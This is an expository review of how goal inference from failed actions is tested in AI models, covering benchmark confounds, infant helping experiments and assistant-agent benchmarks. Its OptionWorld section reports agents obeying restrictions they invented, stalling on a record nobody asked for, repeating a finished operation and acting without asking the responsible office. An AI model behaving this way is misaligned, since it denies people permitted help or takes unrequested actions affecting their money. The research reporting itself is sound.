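Meltzoff's adult could stay silent, but a writer has to choose a verb for every movement, and many of the natural ones, such as "fumbles", "struggles" and "misses", imply that the person wanted something else to happen. Even "but" can signal that the action didn't go as planned.

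### One dumbbell, four stories

A tester can measure how much a model depends on such words by wording one story in several ways. In this example, each version begins by explaining that a toy dumbbell is made of two wooden halves pushed tightly together.

- **Verb:** Mara tries to pull the dumbbell apart but her hand slips.
- **Movements only:** Mara holds the dumbbell by its two ends. Her hands move outwards, and the right one comes off the end. She takes hold again, her hands move outwards, and the left one comes off.
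- **Clamp:** A machine holds the dumbbell by its two ends in a pair of clamps. The clamps move outwards, and the right one comes off the end. They close on the dumbbell again and move outwards, and the left one comes off.
- **Handling:** Mara picks up the dumbbell, turns it over, runs her thumb along it and puts it down.

The model then has to choose which goal the events show: pulling the dumbbell apart, rolling it across the table, lifting it overhead, or no particular goal.

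Three hypothetical models could identify Mara's goal in different ways. A goal-reader uses what she does. A verb-matcher copies whatever follows a phrase such as "tries to", and guesses if there is no such phrase. A script-completer relies on what people usually do with an object like this, which is to pull the two halves apart.

| Version | Goal-reader | Verb-matcher | Script-completer |
|---|---|---|---|
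| Verb | Pull it apart | Pull it apart | Pull it apart |
| Movements only | Pull it apart | Guesses | Pull it apart |
| Clamp | No goal | Guesses | Pull it apart |
| Handling | No goal | Guesses | Pull it apart |

If the test used only the first version, all three models would score 100%. Across all four versions, the goal-reader still scores 100%, but the script-completer scores 50% and the verb-matcher averages 44%.

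A more cautious verb-matcher, one that answered "no goal" whenever it found no revealing verb, would do much better. It would get three of the four versions right and miss only the one that describes bare movements. That version is therefore the most important one to include in a test, and a model should get credit only for answering all four correctly.

The clamp version, which borrows from Meltzoff's mechanical device, has the most disputable right answer. Somebody presumably built the machine and switched it on, perhaps to pull dumbbells apart, and people often talk about machines "trying" to do things. A tester could avoid relying on a single right answer by measuring how much less often a model chooses "pull it apart" for the clamp than for Mara, and comparing that drop with the same drop in people's answers.

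Some published tests already control their wording. *SimpleToM* (2024) uses two-sentence stories written to avoid words such as "see", "notice" and "believe". In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary carries it to the cashier. The reader has to infer that she doesn't know about the mould.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)*, used an automatic filter for a similar purpose. They had GPT-5.2 write worked examples that first described what was visible in a picture and only then interpreted it. The filter rejected any example whose description contained mental-state language. A filter like this could catch "tries to" in a failed-action story but would probably miss subtler clues, such as a stick that comes down "just beside" a button.

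### Hiding the story

A simple way to find other giveaways is to remove the story and see whether a model can still pick the right answer. Guo, Li and Haffari (2023) did this in *DeSIQ* with Social-IQ, a set of questions about videos of people interacting. They trained T5-small, a small language model, on the answer options alone, and it scored 100% on new items with either two or four options.

To find out how, they replaced each right answer with the right answer to a different question. The model still chose the replacement 97% of the time with two options and 100% with four. It had learned what right answers in this dataset look like, regardless of the question. A model without that training might not have found the pattern, but developers do train models on public benchmarks.

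Guo and colleagues repaired the test by using right answers to other questions as the wrong options. With two options, T5-small's score from the options alone fell to 50%, the same as guessing. But many of the new wrong options had little to do with the question. When T5-small read both the question and the options, it scored 73% without the video and 77% with it, so the repaired questions still hardly required the video.

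Li, Veerabadran and colleagues (2025) checked for this problem when building *EgoToM*, a benchmark of videos from cameras that people wear during everyday activities. They had GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 answer every question three times without any video or description, with the options reordered each time, and dropped the questions that either model kept getting right. From about 6,400 clips, roughly 1,700 questions about goals remained, compared with 3,900 about what the person does next. Everyday goals are apparently easier to guess than the exact actions that follow.

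GPT-4 Turbo had also written the wrong options, which often involved doing something for a tutorial, a class or a competition. A model could rule these out without watching the video, so Li and colleagues removed them too.

The bamboo question from Tong and colleagues could do with the same check, because cutting bamboo is the most ordinary of its four options.

### Shuffling and rewording

Shuffling the options helps identify models that favour a particular position, such as the first answer. It often has little effect on accuracy, even when many individual results change. When *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested this on a law-school entrance exam, between 0.5% and 6.2% of each leading model's results changed, compared with 25% to 30% for small models. The small models' average scores barely changed because their gains and losses roughly cancelled out. In *Senses Wide Shut*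 (2026), shuffling did lower Qwen3-Omni's score on misleading questions about videos by 11.2 points, but it made little difference to most of the other models.

Rewording the story tests whether a model has learned particular phrases. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) used GPT-3 to reword ToMi, a false-belief benchmark built from sentence templates, and also changed the names, rooms and objects. Models trained on the original wording did significantly worse on the new version.

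An ordinary paraphrase of a failed action would still reveal the goal. "Mara struggles to separate the halves" shares few words with the original sentence about the dumbbell, but it names the same goal. A tester has to remove the revealing verb rather than replace it with a synonym.

The answer options can also contain revealing wording. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a list and gives each option a probability instead of writing text. They attached reasons to the options in 249 theory-of-mind questions that Jev had previously answered correctly.

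| What accompanied the options | Jev's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.4% |
| Neutral text | 96.8% |
| Reasons that supported their own options | 99.0% |
| The same reasons, swapped between the right answer and a wrong one | 25.3% |

People might also do badly after the swap, since an answer followed by an argument for something else makes little sense. But Jev evidently relied heavily on the reasons. If an option read "cut the bamboo, because his sword missed it", a correct answer would be weak evidence that a model had understood the swing.

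### Fail videos

A silent video has no verbs that a model could match to a goal. Animated tests such as the Baby Intuitions Benchmark share this advantage, but they show simple shapes, while videos of real failures show people.

The best-known collection of failure videos comes from *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video* (Epstein, Chen and Vondrick, 2019). It contains 20,338 clips, more than 50 hours in total, from YouTube compilations of "fails". The causes include clumsiness, bad planning, poor visibility and ice. In one clip, a person tries to jump off a raft but trips into the sea. Workers marked when each failure began and typically agreed to within about half a second.

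The researchers set three tasks for computer-vision models of the time. The first was to label one-second pieces of video as intentional, unintentional or the transition between them. The best model scored 64.0%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The second was to find the moment when the failure began:

| | Within one second |
|---|---|
| People | 88.0% |
| Best model | 75.9% |
| Always choosing the middle of the clip | 53.1% |
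| Guessing | 25.9% |

The third was to predict a failure 1.5 seconds before it happened. The best model's accuracy was only 59.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

None of these tasks requires a model to infer what the person wanted. A model could detect that a man on a raft has suddenly lost his balance without inferring whether he meant to dive, climb down or stay aboard. Measuring the amount of motion isn't enough, though. A program that used only that measure found the right second 50.7% of the time, slightly worse than always choosing the middle.

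Epstein and Vondrick (2020), in *Learning Goals from Failure*, moved closer to goal attribution by training a model to represent the goals behind actions in such videos. They also adjusted its internal representation of a failed action to "correct" it, somewhat as Meltzoff's toddlers performed the act that the adult had failed to complete. The model matched or beat models trained on large collections of successful actions.

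*Black Swan* (2024) turned 1,655 of the Oops! clips into questions for vision-language models, which take in pictures and text. It splits each clip into a beginning, the unexpected event and its aftermath. In the "Detective" task, the viewer sees only the first and last parts and has to infer what happened between them. In the "Reporter" task, the viewer sees the whole clip. In one clip, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree and sends ornaments flying towards a woman.

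| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective, three options | 65.1% | 58.7% | 90.0% |
| Detective, yes or no | 62.4% | 63.2% | 85.3% |
| Reporter, multiple choice | 79.3% | 71.0% | 95.3% |
| Reporter, yes or no | 60.1% | 52.9% | 92.0% |

These models are old, and the human scores come from only one expert, who answered 150 questions of each type. Still, one of GPT-4o's mistakes illustrates how a model that completes familiar scripts goes wrong. It assumed that a garbage truck had picked up the garbage, as garbage trucks usually do, although this one had malfunctioned.

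### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests cover a wider range of activities. For *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026), Gu, Gong and colleagues wrote 8,000 questions about real videos and tested 27 models. Some questions are about people's intentions, and others are about things such as hidden objects or how a scene looks from another viewpoint. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a benchmark with 3,477 recordings from 348 people wearing recording devices. A model has to infer the wearer's goal from pictures, sound and other information. The table compares these results with those from EgoToM.

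| Test | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: the camera wearer's goal | Most above 80% | Nearly 90% |
| Li and colleagues: what the wearer believes | Little over 50% at best | 70% |
| Li and colleagues: what the wearer does next | Little over 50% at best | 77% |
| *Embodied AI Agents*: the wearer's goal | 84% (best) | 93% |
| Gu and colleagues: all questions | 57.3% (best, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 90.6% |

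Models came closest to human scores on questions about goals. In EgoToM, this is partly because the goal questions were easier. They had three options instead of four, and their wrong answers could be quite different from the correct one, whereas wrong answers about beliefs and actions had to fit the camera wearer's real goal. EgoToM's human scores also come from only four people, who answered 225 of the questions. Gu and colleagues' human baseline is much stronger because 11 trained annotators each answered all 8,000 questions, with scores from 84.8% to 95.1%.

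Gu and colleagues also compared three models' scores on pairs of questions about the same videos, including one about physical changes and one about intentions. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the low overall score doesn't imply that the models are especially weak on questions about intentions.

Results for slightly newer models are also mixed. Park and colleagues used MoMentS, a benchmark in which models see frames from videos of social interactions and answer questions about characters' beliefs, intentions and emotions. GPT-5.2 scored 63.0% and Gemini 3.0 Flash 64.8%, while the much older GPT-4o scored 70.7%. When Park and colleagues told the models to describe the visible facts before interpreting them, Gemini's score rose by 6.5 points, but GPT-5.2's fell by 0.4.

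These tests have a more basic limitation for studying failure, because Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo identify each wearer's goal from written notes on what the wearer went on to do. That method is sensible when the wearer succeeds, but if someone tries to fix a bicycle and breaks it, their later actions may be a poor guide to their goal. A model that treats outcomes as goals could then agree with the answer key. The same problem affects IntentQA, another video benchmark, in which one of the four question types involves inferring past intentions from observed outcomes, according to *IntentVLM* (2026).

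Tests of accidents, by contrast, tend not to measure whether models can identify the agent's goal. *iSafetyBench* (2025) covers hazards and accidents in industrial workplaces. Models had to recognise what was happening, but not what the workers had been trying to do, and most of the eight models scored between 35% and 50%.

### Missing the slip or missing the goal

Video removes the verbs that reveal the goal, but a model can then fail the test by missing a visual detail. If it doesn't detect Mara's hand coming off the dumbbell, it can't use that movement to infer her goal, however well it can otherwise reason about people.

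Failed actions are probably hard for models to see. *FineBench* (2026) found that vision-language models recognised people handling objects more reliably than people's movements or interactions, and had particular trouble with subtle body movements. Models also often receive still frames instead of continuous video. Gu and colleagues used 16 evenly spaced frames per video. In a 7.6-second clip, the median length in Oops!, that means about one frame every half second, so a quick slip could happen entirely between two frames.

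Missing speech can cause similar errors. In an example from *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (2025), a man says he is looking for his keys, but the model receives an empty speech transcript. The model's wrong answer is therefore not evidence about its ability to attribute goals.

To separate the two kinds of failure, Gu and colleagues paired 200 of their questions with simpler ones about something a viewer had to recognise first, such as an object or an action. Six of seven models answered 70.5% to 86.0% of the simpler questions correctly, 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points more than on the originals. These models usually recognised what was there but still reached the wrong conclusion. The smallest model did about equally badly on both sets, so its main problem may have been recognising what was shown. The simpler questions covered only what was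 visible in the 16 frames, so they couldn't detect errors caused by events the frames missed.

Another way is to supply the visual facts in words. *Black Swan* gave an open model, LLaVA-Video, human-written captions of the first and last parts of each clip. On 150 Detective questions, its score rose from 58.6% to 65.0%, and to 68.6% when people also described how the two parts differed. The larger gain closes about a third of the gap to the human expert's 90.0% on the full task. But people who caption videos naturally write phrases like "a man tries to jump the fence", so some of the improvement may have come from captions that included the goal.

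A stricter test would combine video with a written description whose verbs don't reveal the goal. Suppose the model watches a video of Mara's hands coming off the ends of the dumbbell. The tester asks whether her hands came off the ends, then asks what she wanted. In a separate session, the tester replaces the video with the story that describes only her movements and asks again what she wanted.

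| Sees the hands come off | Goal from the video | Goal from the text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Wrong | Right | It didn't see what happened. |
| Yes | Wrong | Wrong | It can't infer the goal from these movements. |
| Yes | Wrong | Right | It can infer the goal, but doesn't use what it sees. |
| No | Right | Right | It may have guessed the goal from the dumbbell. |

The tester should ask about the goal before asking about the hands, or ask about the hands in a separate session, because that question could draw attention to the slip. The last row also needs a video of Mara merely handling the dumbbell. As with text, a model that again answers "pull it apart" is basing its answer on the toy.

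## Helping someone whose action is failing

If Mara's hands keep coming off the ends of the dumbbell, an onlooker can name her goal, and he can also help by holding one end while she pulls the other. Psychologists call this instrumental helping because it responds to *instrumental need*, which arises when someone has difficulty completing a goal-directed action. Dunfield (2014), in *A construct divided*, distinguishes it from sharing and comforting.

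According to Dunfield, a helper has to recognise that someone has a problem, work out its cause, and want to do something about it. The remedy depends on the cause. Someone who is crying while their stomach rumbles may be upset because they are hungry, or may be too upset to eat. Offering food solves the problem only in the first case.

It also helps to check whether the person wants help at all. For the woman with the jam jar, that makes five steps:

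| Step | What the helper does | A mistake at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the failure | Sees her hand slip off the lid | Assumes she has finished with the jar |
| Infer the goal | Concludes that she wants the jar open | Tightens the lid for her |
| Find a remedy | Realises that dried jam is holding the lid, and thinks of hot water | Offers a stronger grip, which isn't enough |
| Check that she wants help | Sees that she is still looking for a way to open it | Opens the jar after she has given up on jam |
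| Act | Runs the hot tap | Knows what to do but stays in his chair |

Someone who does nothing may therefore have understood the goal perfectly well.

### Ten problems for an 18-month-old

An infant who picks up a dropped marker may be helping, or may just like picking things up. To tell these apart, Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, showed 24 infants an adult in ten situations. Each situation had a version in which he needed help and a control version in which much the same thing happened but the same help would have been no use to him. Every infant saw five of each, so 12 infants saw each version. These are four of the ten:

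| Task | The adult needs help | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | He drops a marker and reaches for it in vain. | He throws the marker on the floor. |
| Cabinet | He wants to put magazines in a cabinet and bumps into its closed doors. | He bumps into the doors while lifting the magazines on top. |
| Books | A book slips off the stack he is building. | He puts the book beside the stack. |
| Spoon | A spoon falls through a hole in a box, and he can't reach it. He doesn't know about a flap in the side. | He throws the spoon into the box. |

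The cabinet control is particularly good because the adult bumps into the same doors with the same magazines, and opening the doors helps him only if he wants to put the magazines inside.

In six of the ten situations, including all four in the table, infants performed the helpful act significantly more often when the adult needed it. Of the 24 infants, 22 helped at least once. The adult never asked for help, but looked only at the object for ten seconds, then began glancing at the child as well, and after 20 seconds named the problem, for instance by saying "My marker!" Infants performed 84% of the helpful acts in the first ten seconds, before the adult had glanced at them or spoken.

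The spoon task comes closest to testing goal attribution. An infant who copied the adult would push a hand through the hole. To help, the infant has to pursue the adult's goal by a different method, as a model does when it suggests an axe to Kazuha.

The other four situations showed no significant difference, which is harder to interpret. With 12 infants per version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. An infant who did nothing may also have misunderstood the goal, not known how to help or not felt like helping.

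Warneken and Tomasello also tested three young chimpanzees with a familiar caretaker, and the results have the same ambiguity. When she reached for something, the chimpanzees fetched it in 24 of 39 trials, compared with 3 of 39 control trials. They didn't reliably help with the other kinds of problem. Warneken and Tomasello suggest that an outstretched arm makes the goal and the remedy easier to see. A follow-up, *Spontaneous altruism by chimpanzees* (Warneken, Hare and colleagues, 2007), found that chimpanzees helped an unfamiliar human as much as infants did, with or without a reward. This makes unwillingness a less likely explanation for the earlier failures, though the chimpanzees may still have been more willing to help in some situations than in others.

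### A blocked ball and an unsuccessful helper

Infants also help agents that don't look human. In *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent*, Kenward and Gredebäck (2013) showed sixty 17-month-olds a yellow ball with eyes, which an experimenter moved with a magnet under the table. The ball travelled along a barrier of three blocks and then knocked into it repeatedly. In the control condition, the ball made the same movements, but only the middle block was there, so the ball could have gone round it.

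Infants lifted the ball past the barrier in 15% of trials when the barrier was complete and in 5% when it was only a single block (p = .039). In the first group, 40% of infants did this at least once, compared with 23% in the second. These rates are low, and the control wasn't perfect. When Kenward and Gredebäck showed both scenes to 14 adults, all said they would help the ball past the complete barrier, but 57% also said they would help it past the single block.

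The infants may not have been trying to help the ball. In *goal contagion*, an observer takes on a goal after seeing someone else pursue it, without caring about that person. An infant could want the ball on the other side of the barrier just as one of Meltzoff's toddlers might want the dumbbell in two pieces. Kenward and Gredebäck think this is less likely because few infants copied the ball's knocking, even in the control condition. But an infant who had taken on the goal of getting the ball past the barrier would have had no reason to knock. Either way, the infant has to represent what the ball was trying to do. The difference matters more if the ball gives up, because an infant who only wants the goal completed would keep pursuing it.

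A helper can fail too, and an observer then can't recognize the help from the outcome alone. In *The Development of Infants’ Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2015) showed infants a cartoon circle trying to climb a hill. One shape pushed it up and another pushed it down. The circle later approached one of them.

When the helper had pushed the circle to the top, 12-month-olds looked for 27 seconds if the circle approached the hinderer and 11 seconds if it approached the helper. They seem to have expected it to prefer the helper. In another version, the helper pushed but it and the circle slid back down, so the circle ended at the bottom whether the helper or the hinderer had pushed it. The 12-month-olds' looking times then did not differ significantly (12 and 16 seconds), while 16-month-olds again looked longer when the circle approached the hinderer.

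Each group had only eight 12-month-olds, so their result doesn't show that they ignored the helper's intention. In a third experiment, which left the outcome ambiguous, infants of that age did take the intention into account. The obvious failure in the earlier experiment may have distracted them from it. Lee and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kiley Hamlin in which 8-month-olds, but not 5-month-olds, reached for a character that had tried and failed to help rather than one that had tried and failed to hinder. Infants may find it easier to choose for themselves than to work out what the circle would choose.

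### Helping before the goal is certain

A helper who waits until the goal is certain may act too late. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a program that acts on a probability for each possible goal instead of waiting for certainty.

One of their tests is a two-player version of the gem game, in which a person wants one of four gems and an assistant can fetch keys or unlock doors. CLIPS receives the map, the person's moves and anything the person says. For each gem, it computes a joint plan for the person and the assistant. After every move, it updates the gems' probabilities by inverse planning, using the noisy policy described earlier. When the person speaks, a language model estimates how probable those words would be if the person were summarising each plan, and CLIPS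 uses these estimates to update the gems' probabilities.

It doesn't count the assistant's own moves as evidence. If it did, an assistant that had stood still so far might conclude that the person wanted a gem that required no help.

CLIPS then chooses the action that leaves the lowest expected cost, averaged over the gems according to their probabilities. In one problem, a person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two. One of them leads to both the blue and the green gem, and CLIPS chooses that one. Some invented figures show why this can be sensible even when the other door is better for the likelier gem:

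| Steps still needed | She wants blue (60%) | She wants green (40%) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock the first door | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| Unlock the door that leads to both | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An assistant that acted only on the most probable goal would open the first door, and the person would face a long detour 40% of the time.

In the experiments, CLIPS observed the person's moves and instructions, made its final estimates, and then planned its help. The table compares its results on 30 gem problems with those of GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images, and of 100 people, who each saw half the problems.

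| | CLIPS | People | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to the true goal | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Share of chosen actions that were right | 97% | 83% | 39% |
| Share of right actions that were chosen | 97% | 85% | 37% |

GPT-4V barely beat chance, since guessing among four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25. But the model is now very old, and it received only the last frame of each animation. OpenAI's o3 later did far better on a similar game.

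A version of CLIPS that used only the person's words gave the true goal a probability of 0.55, while one that used only the person's moves gave it 0.31. So most of the information was in the request, and the moves helped to interpret it. In a second test, set in a simulated home, a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant can infer from the plates that it should bring three of each.

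None of this requires interpreting a failed action. The closest case is a person who asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS fetches both, so it can fill in an incomplete request. But it assumes that the person is pursuing one of the listed goals and expects the assistant to cooperate, so it can't account for someone who has stopped wanting a gem.

### Instructions through smart glasses

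*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simulated world in which a language model helps someone who is wearing smart glasses. The model sees what the wearer sees and can speak, stay silent or declare the task finished, but can't touch anything. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, plays the wearer and turns the advice into actions. A task counts as a success only if every required object ends up in the right state.

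There are 120 tasks, 20 in each of six categories. The simulated wearer completes all of them with perfect advice and none without advice. Wang and colleagues tested 12 models. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded on 41.7% of the tasks.

| Category | What calls for help | Claude Fable 5.1 | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | A question, such as which supplier is cheaper | 85% | 53% |
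| Prevention | A mistake the wearer is about to make | 50% | 24% |
| Finding | A missing object | 40% | 23% |
| Accessibility | A request from a wearer who can't see | 30% | 33% |
| Planning | A job with limited time or equipment | 25% | 18% |
| Guidance | A job the wearer doesn't know how to do | 20% | 12% |

With 20 tasks in a category, a score of 50% has a 95% interval of about 30% to 70%, so small differences mean little.

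Prevention is the only category in which nobody asks for help with the problem. The wearer follows a mostly correct plan with an error in it, and the assistant should stay quiet until the error is near. In one task, the wearer is about to bake dough without scoring it. In another, they are about to dry a clean cup with a towel they used earlier to wipe a table.

These tasks require the assistant to notice a failure, but seldom to infer an unusual goal from it. In many of them, an order or a checklist gives the goal, and the assistant has to spot the action that doesn't fit. If the order is for two wines and a burger, for example, a third bottle is plainly a mistake. Noticing the mistake at the right moment is still hard. When Wang and colleagues paused the scene and asked whether to stop the wearer, GPT-5.6 Sol identified 75% of the mistakes, but it prevented only 15% of them live.

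One Finding task is closer to the failures in earlier sections. The wearer has looked for a wallet in a cabinet that resembles the right one but is in the wrong room. The assistant has to recognize that the search failed because of a false belief and direct the wearer to the kitchen. It doesn't have to work out that the wearer wants the wallet.

Wang and colleagues traced each failed task to the model's first important mistake and sorted these into six types:

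- misreading something visible
- losing track of earlier events
- applying the wrong rule or missing a consequence
- making a bad plan
- giving an instruction that the wearer can't carry out
- speaking at the wrong time, or not at all

The first two types accounted for between 70.4% and 85.7% of first mistakes, depending on the model. When GPT-5.6 Sol could keep notes, its score rose from 15% to 30% on Prevention and from 25% to 40% on Finding, which supports the idea that memory was part of the problem. None of the six types involves misunderstanding what the wearer wanted, but this is only weak evidence that models are good at inferring goals, because most of these tasks state the goal.

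The simulated wearer is also unusually obedient, as it is instructed to follow the assistant and not to fix a faulty plan. To see how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues had three people play the wearer on 36 tasks. With Fable 5.1 as the assistant, they completed 15 or 16 tasks each, compared with 13 for Gemini. But the people were playing the same role, so the result doesn't show what happens when someone ignores the assistant, loses patience or changes their mind.

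### Needs that nobody states

A personal assistant may also have to notice for itself that something is going wrong. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) simulates 60 days in each of eight people's lives. Each life contains 24 problems that the assistant has to discover from messages, records and events. For example, an insurer might list a premium as unpaid although the bank issued a receipt. The assistant has to connect the two records, get any permission it needs and protect the person's insurance cover before a deadline.

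Six systems went through every life three times. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each system reached each stage.

| | Identified the problem | Had the evidence in time | Took a suitable step | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 80.7 | 77.8 | 68.6 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek | 86.3 | 78.1 | 57.1 | 48.3 |
| Fable | 60.2 | 54.9 | 40.6 | 36.1 |
| Qwen | 63.0 | 54.3 | 40.8 | 35.8 |
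| Gemini | 56.2 | 48.1 | 37.5 | 30.7 |
| Grok | 58.9 | 50.2 | 28.0 | 23.6 |

Astra ran in different software from the other five, so its lead may not come entirely from the model. The stages also distinguish problems that a single score would combine. Gemini and Grok had the evidence in time about equally often, but Grok then took a suitable step much less often.

Zhang and colleagues set aside failures due only to ordinary limits such as quotas, then classified the remaining 1,936. In 30.2%, the system never found, combined or retained the necessary facts. In 21.3%, it failed to take an available step or adjust one that wasn't working. In another 18.9%, it obeyed a restriction it had invented. In most of the rest, the records didn't establish the cause.

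Some of the invented restrictions came from a system misreading its own failed action. Qwen asked for a rent review, and the office replied that the evidence didn't match the procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing and made a note to retry once it arrived. Five days later, Qwen was still waiting for a record the office had never asked for.

OptionWorld therefore tests whether a system notices trouble without being asked, which InteractiveWorld mostly doesn't. But the trouble appears as a conflict between records or an expected event that never happens, so the system doesn't watch a person try something and fail. The goal is also usually one that almost anybody would have, such as keeping their insurance.

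### Mistakes that fix themselves

Someone who notices a mistake still has to decide whether to step in. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in *When to Intervene?*, with AI agents making the mistakes. They collected 1,403 errors from recordings of agents using websites and office software. The agents corrected 725 (52%) without help.

In one recording, an agent looking for a flight types "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It notices the problem one step later and returns to the airline's site three steps after that. The median correction took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, though the slowest took 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9% of its errors in desktop tasks, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6%.

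A helper could use these rates to decide when to step in. Suppose an interruption wastes one minute and an uncorrected error wastes five. If the agent corrects 66% of its errors, waiting wastes an average of 0.34 × 5 = 1.7 minutes, so the helper should step in. If an uncorrected error wastes only two minutes, waiting wastes an average of 0.68 minutes and is the better choice. If nobody can undo a mistake, stepping in is justified even when the mistake is unlikely.

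The average rate is a crude guide, so Duan and colleagues built a program that predicts from the last few steps whether an agent will correct a particular error. It caught 59% to 75% of the errors that agents never corrected, depending on the model, and about 70% of its warnings were right.

Waiting may also help an agent correct later errors. After an agent had corrected one error, it corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of other errors. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents learn from their own corrections. But some types of error may be easier to correct than others, which would produce the same pattern.

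The researchers never intervened, so they can't say whether the agents that stayed stuck would have recovered with help. The rates also may not apply to people, who may recover more often, as the players learning unfamiliar games did.

### Unwanted help

An assistant can correctly infer the goal behind a failed action and still do the wrong thing. Suppose the woman gives up on the jar because dinner is in ten minutes and she doesn't want to spoil her appetite. An assistant that then opens the jar or makes the toast is pursuing a goal she no longer has.

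None of the model tests described here measures this error. InteractiveWorld's simulated wearer doesn't abandon a task, and CLIPS can't represent a person who wants nothing. The controls in Warneken and Tomasello's experiment come closer, because an infant who fetched every marker from the floor would have done badly on them. But the adult in those controls had never wanted the marker back, whereas the woman did want the jam. A test of abandoned goals would need one person who tries to open the jar, fails and puts it away, and another who fails and goes to fetch a cloth.

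A related mistake is to keep working on a goal that someone has already reached. In OptionWorld, Gemini carried out an operation on day 6, received confirmation on day 7, and still tried to repeat it on days 7, 9 and 13. The simulation rejected the repeats, but a real bank might have sent a payment twice.

The assistant also makes mistakes by acting when it should have asked. In another OptionWorld case, a letter says that a bank has paused a mortgage instalment because of hardship, but the bank still plans to take the full payment. In one run, DeepSeek asked the responsible office to apply the pause and succeeded. In another, it proposed pausing the payment without asking the office, and failed. It correctly inferred in both runs that the person didn't want to lose the money, but in the second it assumed that the letter settled a question only the office could answer.

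CLIPS can't ask questions, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list as a limitation. In the example with the two red doors, suppose that asking which gem the person wants takes one step. The assistant could then open the first door for the blue gem and the other door for the green one, for an expected total of 1 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.8 steps. That is slightly fewer than the 6 steps it can expect without asking. If asking took two steps, the assistant would do better not to ask and to open the door that leads to both gems.

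Caution about acting can also stop an assistant from asking. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max a note that wrongly banned it from contacting anyone about a problem. The model made a permitted inquiry in only 5 of 60 attempts. When they corrected the note to allow questions but not commitments, it inquired in all 60. It made no contact in 360 trials where the ban was real, so the correction hadn't made it careless.

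## Whether test scores predict helpful behaviour by agents

A developer building a household assistant might expect a model that answers 95% of questions about failed actions correctly to be good at helping someone who is struggling to open a jar. Research on people gives some support for this expectation. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 study in which groups whose members did better on a theory-of-mind test also did better on a wide range of tasks, even when they communicated only through text.

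For a model, the argument from score to behaviour needs four premises:

1. The score reflects goal attribution.
2. The model also attributes goals when nobody asks about them.
3. It turns the goal it has attributed into the right action.
4. The failures it meets in use resemble the ones in the test.

### A high score without anyone's beliefs

In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested current models and found another way to score well without the ability under test, besides memorising items or using revealing cues. In one of their tasks, five people must schedule five meetings. Two of them learn that an appointment they thought they could move is now fixed, and they tell either the whole group or just one other person. The model must work out the best schedule for each person, given what that person knows.

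A much simpler method, which ignores what anyone believes, is to find the best schedule given the real facts and attribute it to everybody. This gives a correct answer in 466 of 485 cases (96.1%). Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 19 of the remaining cases right, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got 10 each. A test of failed actions would have the same weakness if nearly everyone in it wanted what people usually want from a jar, because a model could score well without working out each person's goal.

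### Mary and the mouldy chips

The second premise is about applied attribution, and *SimpleToM* measures how far models' applied attribution falls short of their explicit attribution. Its 2026 version has 1,147 stories, each with three questions. For a story about a can of mouldy Pringles, the questions are whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Only the first question mentions what she knows, but the answers to the other two also depend on it.

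The researchers tested 21 models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the newest, with GPT-4o for comparison. Guessing would score 50%.

| | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini | 85.4 | 66.8 | 41.3 |
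| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |

GPT-4o scored 15.3% on the yes-or-no question, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It consistently answered that Mary was unreasonable to buy the chips, apparently because the model itself had information about the mould. Rewording the question made little difference. GPT-4o and two other models never scored above 30% on any version. People answered the questions for 50 of the stories much more consistently, so the stories probably didn't cause the low scores.

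More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. OpenAI's o1 scored 32.5% on the last question at its normal setting and 33.3% at its high one. In one story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox that has a venomous snake hidden inside. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would worry about safety and call animal control, but it never considered whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

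The researchers then tried several kinds of help on three older models. These are the scores for whether the person's action was reasonable:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 15.3 | 24.9 | 10.0 |
| "Think step by step" | 39.2 | 39.4 | 35.2 |
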